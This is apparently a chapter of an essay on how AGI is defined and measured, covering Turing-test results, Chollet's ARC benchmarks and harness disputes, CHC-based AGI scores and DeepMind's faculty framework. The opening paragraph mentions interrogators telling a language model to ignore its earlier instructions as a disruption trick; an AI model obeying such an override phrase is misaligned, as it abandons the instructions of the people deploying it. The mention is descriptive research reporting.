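The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games, for example about the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typing error, and the flow of the conversation. They seldom said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore its earlier instructions, but they were most accurate when they did.

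Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it did not know something were right more often than most. ELIZA sometimes passed as human for a similar reason. People thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, presumably because they had become used to polite ones.

The persona's effect is the clearest evidence of what the test measured. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 36 per cent of games when it was given minimal instructions, and in 73 per cent when it was also given the persona. The model could do the same mathematics either way, and its score doubled because Jones and Bergen told it to write like a laconic teenager who didn't know much. They reply that it makes no difference whether a model's behaviour comes from a prompt or from training, since developers could train the persona in. That answers the worry about who deserves credit for the result, but training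 the persona in wouldn't make the model better at mathematics either.

They also argue that tricks alone cannot explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. This is partly right, because slang would not have helped a program that couldn't follow the conversation. But the human witnesses lost to GPT-4.5 nearly three times out of four, and nobody would infer that they were less intelligent or less human than the machine. GPT-4.5 better matched what interrogators expected of a human stranger. Jones and Bergen themselves conclude that the test directly measures humanlikeness, not intelligence.

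The result shows that a language model could stand in for a stranger in a short chat without the other person noticing, which matters to anyone worried about fraud. It is weak evidence of general intelligence, because the interrogators mostly didn't look for it. The model can't have relied on a table like Block's, because its 405 billion adjustable numbers are far too few to store a reply to everything a person might type in even a few messages. But there are many other ways to get through a five-minute chat without general intelligence.

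### Two hours instead of five minutes

Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had agreed on a much stricter version in 2002, when they bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee chooses three judges and three human opponents. Each judge interviews the computer and all three people by text for two hours each, so a trial includes 24 hours of interviews. Each test session has at least three trials.

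To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four players from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Players may invent a life history, so the computer can adopt a persona. In two hours, a judge has time to teach the computer a game, return to something it said earlier or work through French's rating questions. A judge chosen for the purpose is more likely to try these.

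The 2025 experiment did not settle the bet, which runs to the end of 2029. Matthew Barnett (2020) posted a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether an AI will pass under the Kurzweil-Kapor rules before 2030, and forecasters have put the chance at 85 per cent. An AI that passes will have shown much more than GPT-4.5 did. It could still lack abilities that do not come up in typed conversation, and two hours is too short to show whether it can learn a new job over months.

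### Whether critics moved the goalposts

Few researchers now treat passing a Turing test as proof of AGI, and critics could accuse them of changing the standard after a machine met it. Turing expected that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Some researchers adopted his test as the standard. Hayes and Ford quote a 1993 textbook that defines AI as the effort to build a system that can reliably pass it. Anyone who accepted that standard and gave it up only after 2025 should explain why.

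But the main objections are much older than the result. Block published his in 1981, and in 1995 Hayes and Ford wanted to move the test "from the textbooks to the history books." *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012) urged researchers to build computers that interact with people instead of imitating them, at a time when no machine was close to passing. French's position is easier to challenge than the others' because he also held that passing would be sufficient for intelligence. If a machine passed a rigorous test that included his own questions, he would have to call it intelligent or retract what he wrote in 1990.

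Kurzweil's record is also evidence against the charge. When the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had passed, he rejected the claim, the Daily Dot reported, even though he had a $20,000 bet that a machine would pass by 2029. The rules he had agreed to twelve years earlier required two-hour interviews, so he was keeping to a standard he had already published.

The standard for passing the Turing test changes as machines improve, because judges stop treating an ability as a mark of humanity once machines have it. Hayes and Ford recall that Pascal's calculator astonished European academics three hundred years ago, when few people could do arithmetic and no machine had done it before. After ELIZA became well known, judges at the Loebner competition recognised other programs as soon as they gave a reply that resembled one of ELIZA's. A machine could therefore pass one year and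 fail the next without having changed. This is easier to explain if the test measures whether people can recognise their own kind than if it measures the machine's intelligence.

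## Learning new skills efficiently: Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

The interrogator in a Turing test sees what a machine can do, but not how it gained that ability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, meaning how much new skill a system gains relative to the experience and built-in knowledge it gets. He also designed the ARC test to go with this definition. AI models scored below 1 per cent on its third version in March 2026, and less than six months later one of them scored 99.9 per cent under one of the two official conditions.

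### How developers buy skill

People who play chess well had to learn it, and they could have used the same ability to learn many other things, so their skill is good evidence of intelligence. But Deep Blue became a champion without general abilities such as planning and learning, which many researchers in the 1970s had thought a champion chess program would need.

Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill for a system by building in knowledge about the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by adding training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. It had also learned to play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

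In the extreme case, a program could store a vast number of situations with the right action for each, and respond to a new situation by copying the action from the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it would not be much more intelligent than Block's table of conversations.

This argument also answers the complaint that critics stop calling an achievement intelligent as soon as a machine manages it. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the engineer has used intelligence and the program only records the result. In Chollet's view, people who were unimpressed by Deep Blue had not changed their standard for intelligence, because playing chess well is different from being able to learn it.

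### What the formula counts

Chollet's formula compares systems over a *scope*, a set of tasks that each have a value reflecting how much they matter. A system's *priors* are the share of a task's solution that it already contains before training. Its *experience* is the relevant information it meets during training and has not yet absorbed. *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that the system must still work out because neither its initial design nor the shortest program that fits the training examples contains it. Leaving aside the averaging over different possible courses of training, each task contributes

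value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over the scope.

Suppose two learners reach the same score on a task, and so get the same mark on an ordinary test, but one needs 10 examples and the other 10,000. Both start with 20 per cent of the solution built in, and each example contains another 8 per cent. The fast learner absorbs everything, so its experience comes to 0.8, and adding the built-in 0.2 makes the denominator 1. The slow learner absorbs so little each time that 8 per cent of the solution is still new to it in nearly every example, and its experience adds up to about 800. If value and skill are both 1 and the generalization difficulty is 0.5, the fast learner gets 0.5 and the slow one about 0.0006.

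But needing only ten examples is not enough for a high score. If the developers had written nearly the whole solution into the fast learner, it would have almost nothing left to work out, and its generalization difficulty would be close to zero. The table of AIXI's moves that scores almost perfectly on universal intelligence would also have a generalization difficulty close to zero, for the same reason.

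Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees one point at −0.75 labeled "false" and another at 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that only positive numbers are true. The next point, at −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Legg and Hutter built a preference for simple hypotheses into their measure, but Chollet holds that a system that always picks the simplest program consistent with the data will do well only on tasks that need no generalization. His formula still uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure priors, experience and generalization difficulty, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

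*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. A student who learned slowly for decades and became a great physicist would score low on Chollet's measure, though few people would call her unintelligent. Chollet wanted a definition that would direct research towards systems that can cope with the unexpected, and he does not claim that his is the only true one.

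### Why Chollet wants a human standard

Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised, and he compares it with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at many sports, including ones that didn't exist while the human body was evolving, but no one is fit enough to survive on the surface of Venus. Thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

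Chollet concludes that a system is intelligent only relative to some scope, and that the choice of scope is subjective. He thinks researchers should measure general AI against human intelligence, because at present they can meaningfully assess only tasks that matter to people. He therefore rejects universal intelligence, which puts every agent on one absolute scale, and calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but "necessary".

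Leike and Hutter's results on the choice of reference machine support the first part of this argument. But "necessary" is too strong, because the argument shows that someone must choose a scope, not that the scope must be human. A biologist could choose a scope made up of problems that octopuses face, and the formula would work the same way. The formula depends on people only through the values that the tester gives to tasks.

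The human standard enters the test a second time, through what test-takers may know already. Chollet doubts that anyone can fully measure a system's prior knowledge, so he proposes comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, and he takes the standard from human infants. Developmental psychologists use the term *core knowledge* for what people seem to be born with, and Chollet lists four kinds:

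- objects hold together, persist and affect each other by contact
- some objects are agents that pursue goals
- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted
- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Many other animals share most of this core knowledge. The test leaves out language, arrows and pictures of familiar things, which people have to learn about. Chollet acknowledges that a machine without some of the core knowledge would be at a disadvantage. A nonhuman learner might therefore do badly for reasons unrelated to how well it learns. He also concedes that psychologists have not settled what infants know. He describes ARC as a test of a "human-like form" of general intelligence, which is more accurate than calling it a test of intelligence as such.

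### One puzzle, step by step

Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and its first version is now known as ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private. Each puzzle gives an average of about three examples, each showing an input grid and the matching output grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

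In one sample puzzle, the input contains a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart, and in the output the red shape touches the blue one. A person might solve it like this:

1. Group adjoining cells of the same colour, which gives one red object and one blue object.
2. Compare the two grids and notice that only the red object has moved.
3. Look for a rule that fits every example. "Move red four cells down" might fit one of them, but "move red towards blue until they touch" fits them all.
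4. Draw the output for the new input from scratch, choosing the height and width of the grid and the colour of every cell.

One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. The solver gets three tries and after each one learns only whether it was correct. The puzzle draws on core knowledge about objects and contact. Every puzzle in the set is different, so memorising the solutions to others should not help.

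### What each version changed

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the history of the earlier versions. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of handwritten operations. Language models' scores barely improved as the models grew. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent.

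ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes. In 2019 Chollet listed ARC's all-or-nothing marking among its weaknesses and suggested measuring how much feedback a solver needed, so the new scoring is closer to his definition than the old scoring was.

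| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find the rule behind example grids | Combine several such rules | Discover a game's rules and goal by playing |
| Human check | At least one of three high-IQ people solved each puzzle | More than 400 untrained people took part | At least two of ten people finished each game |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds a puzzle | 5 minutes a puzzle | 7.4 minutes an attempt |
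| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

To score a level, the foundation divides the human baseline number of actions by the number the AI took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more because the first ones are partly tutorials. An AI that takes more than five times the baseline has to stop.

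The human figures come from 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in San Francisco. The foundation considered a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. It excludes people who got stuck, so it describes a fairly successful player.

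### From half a per cent to 99.9

At the launch, the foundation used the second-best of the ten players as its baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 per cent. In April the foundation published scores based on the median instead, which put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent. The table shows scores from then on, using the foundation's official set-up. The figures for the next three models come from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the figure for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

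| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, rescored) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra a second score, 99.9 per cent, under different conditions. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the same two figures at the end of October.

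### Two harnesses

The two scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that gives a model the task, its memory and its tools during a test. The foundation at first wanted no harnesses on its official leaderboard. It argued that a real AGI would not need outside help with a new task, and that a clever harness might reflect its author's intelligence. In one trial, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The paper concludes that such gains do not carry over to unfamiliar games. But neither game was among the three that the harness builders had worked with, so the trial shows that the gains carried over to one unfamiliar game and not the other.

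OpenAI raised a different problem in July. The official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep that reasoning and summarise the older parts of a long game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's resulting score of 38.3 per cent with the official 7.8. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

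Chollet replied that a harness made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, was not allowed. General settings available to every customer were acceptable if the tester reported them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also lets a model use its maker's features for keeping its reasoning and condensing long conversations.

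Memory made more difference to Astra than extra reasoning did. On the Standard harness it scored 62.7 per cent at the highest reasoning effort, but with the Provider Adapter it scored 96.7 per cent even with the effort set to "none". The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's July settings, which were much the same as Astra's. Astra also scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the official set-up. The jump to 99.9 per cent needed both a better model and a better memory.

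Which score matters more depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that OpenAI's rivals cannot use its adapter. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember why they made their last move, and ARC Prize did not make them rely only on written notes.

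### Whether the tests measured efficient learning

Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to still distinguish people from machines after machines could finish the games, but found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, treats action efficiency as equivalent to learning efficiency. By that standard, Astra learned these games more efficiently than the people did.

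But the score counts only actions, which stand for the experience a player gains inside the game. It leaves out what the player learned beforehand, which Chollet's formula includes. People bring a lifetime of experience to the games too, but Chollet objected to OpenAI Five because a developer can supply practice on a scale no person could match. If a model has trained on thousands of similar games, its priors are higher and the generalization difficulty is lower, so the same small number of actions indicates less intelligence.

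The score also ignores reasoning, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves, or test a plan internally, without using an action. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 a game if it covered all 55 games in the set, while human participants earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula does not count computation either, although he suggested in 2019 that other versions could.

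The foundation has evidence that models were trained on puzzles like those in the earlier tests. When it checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the correct colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or explained the colour code. Even if no private puzzle leaked, a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the correct solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation believes this happened with both earlier tests, by design or by accident.

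The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of practice harder but not impossible. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, and its gains were much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of one familiar kind of game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Astra also came after the format was public, so its score may also reflect such training.

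There is better evidence that Astra was not just recalling games. ARC Prize describes how Astra recorded the objects, rules and plans of an unfamiliar game in a compact algebraic shorthand it made up as it played. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, finds this impressive but says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

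Construct validity is a further problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Chollet predicted in 2019 that a program at human level on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he said this might be completely wrong. Results so far have not supported the prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 per cent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 per cent on the official version of ARC-AGI-3. Its poor memory in the official set-up explains some of the gap, but even with OpenAI's settings it was far from solving the games.

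### Why a high score is not AGI

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's launch post that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That claim is limited to the benchmark. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike most of what people have to learn.

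The nonhuman learner might finish every game in fewer moves than a person, since the games contain no words, and still not be an AGI under the definition, because it cannot hold a conversation, which people can learn to do. The imitator and the collection would fail both the games and the definition because neither can learn. The emulation would learn as efficiently as the adult it copies. Whether it meets the definition depends on which humans "any skill a human can" refers to, a question that Legg and Hassabis's shared definition also raises.

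The foundation calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI a moving target and releases new versions of its test as models improve. A critic could complain that it will always have a harder test ready, but the definition has stayed the same, and Legg's team would likewise keep looking for tasks that people can do and a machine cannot. The foundation's caution also predates Astra's score. Chollet wrote in 2019 that ARC was meant to test "broad" generalization, a step below the "extreme" kind that he identifies with general intelligence. The name ARC-AGI is harder to defend, since it suggests that solving the test would amount to AGI.

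Chollet has become more positive about language models. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money away from other approaches. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents this as his current view, but his more recent work is less dismissive. *ARC-AGI-3*, whose benchmark he designed, credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but in April 2026 it still placed machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "well outside our reach". Chollet was also one of five people who reviewed ARC Prize's September post before publication. The post calls Astra a "step-function change" and says the foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

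## Matching human cognitive abilities one by one

ARC's puzzles and games mainly test whether a player can work out unfamiliar rules. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts this skill as part of one of the ten abilities it requires for AGI. The list comes from the psychology of human intelligence, where researchers have spent over a century finding out which mental test scores correlate.

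### How psychologists arrived at the abilities

Charles Spearman proposed the general factor, g, in 1904 to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Later psychologists noticed that some tests are more closely correlated than others. Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group of people and gets the correlations below (the figures are invented). A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other.

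| | Vocabulary | History facts | Shape puzzles | Letter series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| History facts | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Letter series | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so a single quantity that affects all four tests could explain part of the pattern, but it could not explain why vocabulary correlates more closely with history than with shape puzzles. Explaining that requires two more quantities, one that affects the tests of acquired knowledge and one that affects the tests of reasoning about new material. *Factor analysis* estimates how many such quantities are needed to explain a table of correlations and how strongly each affects each test. A simpler version of the calculation finds the single weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among people. Here it captures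 57.5 per cent. With real tests of people it typically captures 40 to 60 per cent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

*Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory*, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges the results of many such studies in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a series. Narrow abilities that correlate with each other make up a broad ability, such as fluid reasoning or crystallized knowledge, and g is at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues consider CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and point out that almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now draw on it.

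A factor summarises test scores and need not correspond to anything in the brain. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small mental processes and any two tests shared some of them. Other psychologists think abilities strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and people learn more words by reading.

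### An AGI score out of 100

Hendrycks's 32 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC theory. They define an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They weight every ability equally, at 10 points each, to reward breadth. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

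| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
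| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some of the tasks are tests that psychologists use in clinics. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person must work out the rule for sorting cards from being told only whether each choice is right. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the narrow ability that this test measures. Hendrycks and colleagues tested knowledge mostly with school exams and existing AI benchmarks. A machine gets full points for science if it earns the top mark on two of three US Advanced Placement exams, which secondary-school students take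 for college credit. That mark often puts a student in the top fifth of those who take the exam. One requirement for common sense is a score above 85 per cent on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

Definitions that match human cognitive abilities one by one usually treat a benchmark as a minimum and let graders add their own questions. This keeps the definition from going out of date with any one test, but two graders can reach different totals for the same model.

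The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every area tested. Many professors would fall short because they have forgotten their calculus or cannot keep a beat. The paper reports no human scores, so nobody knows what a typical graduate would get, and GPT-5's score of 57 does not mean that it has 57 per cent of a typical graduate's ability. The emulation, which copies an average adult, would surely score less than 100.

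GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten abilities, but neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories. A language model stops learning when its training ends, so users put everything relevant, such as a program's entire code, into the text the model is processing. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. In February 2026 Hassabis repeated that current systems can't count as AGI until their jaggedness is eliminated, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

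Nobody appears to have published a score for any 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra would presumably score above 57, but its success at ARC's games is weak evidence about its hearing or long-term memory.

### What an average hides

Suppose a machine scores 100 per cent in nine abilities and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90 per cent, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 per cent because the single zero makes the product zero. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, a machine with a total of 90 per cent that cannot store memories. They say it would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the ten separate scores as well as the total.

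The choice of average affects claims about progress, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI. It doesn't change which machines count as AGI, because each ability is worth at most 10 points and a machine needs full marks in all of them to reach 100.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strengths should not make up for severe weaknesses. The proposed measure uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent, p. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the mean is

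M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's final score averages the results over every value of p from −1 to 1.

| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
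| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts from a score of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point more than the total in *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati gets 16 per cent by replacing each zero with a millionth of full marks. A number a thousand times smaller would give a geometric mean of about 8 per cent, and one a thousand times larger would give about 31. The final score is much less sensitive to this choice. With true zeros, GPT-5 would get about 22 per cent instead of 24.

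The geometric mean is also too sensitive to small gains. If the machine with nine perfect abilities improved from 0 to 1 per cent in the tenth, its arithmetic mean would rise from 90 to 90.1 per cent, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 63 per cent. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 70 per cent in on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati calculates that an unweighted geometric mean of that ability's five parts is only 5 per cent.

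Anyone would score zero on some ability if a tester divided abilities finely enough. A deaf person might score zero on auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then put that person's general intelligence at zero, which is absurd. An average this strict makes sense only for abilities that a general intelligence must have.

Fourati supports the score of 24 per cent by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18 per cent for the Pro version and 10 per cent for another. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests are not on a common scale. Claude Opus 5 had scored 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026, and ARC's designers did not conclude that it was 90 per cent of the way to AGI.

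### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues published Google DeepMind's alternative in March 2026. Its 13 authors include Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author of *Levels of AGI*, but not Hassabis. They list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking
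- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

The last two of the ten faculties are problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues treat them as composites because each draws on several basic faculties.

CHC theory rests mainly on correlations between test scores. Burnell and colleagues also draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, so their list of abilities differs. They list social cognition as a separate ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they want testers to measure it separately. They also treat memory as one faculty, since the human division into short-term and long-term memory may not apply to machines.

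The scores depend on how the abilities are grouped and weighted. Three of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* concern memory. If Hendrycks and colleagues had merged these three into one and weighted the resulting eight abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 65 per cent instead of 57.

Burnell and colleagues propose a procedure with three stages:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks are unpublished, and an independent third party checks both the tasks and the results.
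2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same access to tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and they plot the ten percentages as a "cognitive profile".

There is no overall score, so a strength in one faculty cannot hide a weakness in another. But testers have to combine many tasks into each faculty's percentage, so strong results on some tasks can still hide weak results on others.

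Burnell and colleagues do not name a profile that would make a system an AGI, but they comment on several. They say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty but not of all ten together, because many people below the median in one faculty are above it in another.

They also say that a system below the median in even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". Like the strict reading of Legg's test, this would count against most people and against the emulation. The description would fit a system far below the median better than one just below it.

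The paper includes profiles of three hypothetical systems but no real ones. When they launched the framework, Burnell and colleagues said that good tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests through Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and said it would announce the winners on 1 June. Nobody seems to have published a profile of a real system since.

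In November 2026, Google DeepMind released another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam. Its 544 prompts test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The benchmark is useful for checking jaggedness, but it does not show how a system compares with people in each of the ten faculties.

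### A common factor in AI scores

Psychologists derived their list from the way human test scores correlate. Several researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90 per cent, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

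These figures are higher than the 40 to 60 per cent typical of people, but they may partly reflect differences in when the models were released. If a psychologist tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together, the older children would do better at nearly everything, and the scores would correlate strongly for that reason alone. Newer language models likewise tend to beat older ones at everything. When Krakauer adjusted for release date, the figure fell from 90 to 77 per cent, which is still high.

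Part of what remains may come from training, because most models learn from much the same internet text and companies aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on questions very similar to those in a test. A company that did this for every popular benchmark would raise all its scores at once, which would look like general ability.

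Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword questions or use similar new ones. Burnell and colleagues would keep the questions secret. This is safer, but outsiders then have to trust whoever checks the questions.

Even if training on the tests had played no part, a common factor would not show that models have a broad range of abilities. An ability that every model lacks cannot affect the correlations, because all the models get the same score on it. If no model could store long-term memories, for example, the common factor could be just as strong. Strong correlations among five written tests suggest that a model good at four of them will be good at the fifth, but they don't show whether it can follow a film or remember yesterday's conversation.

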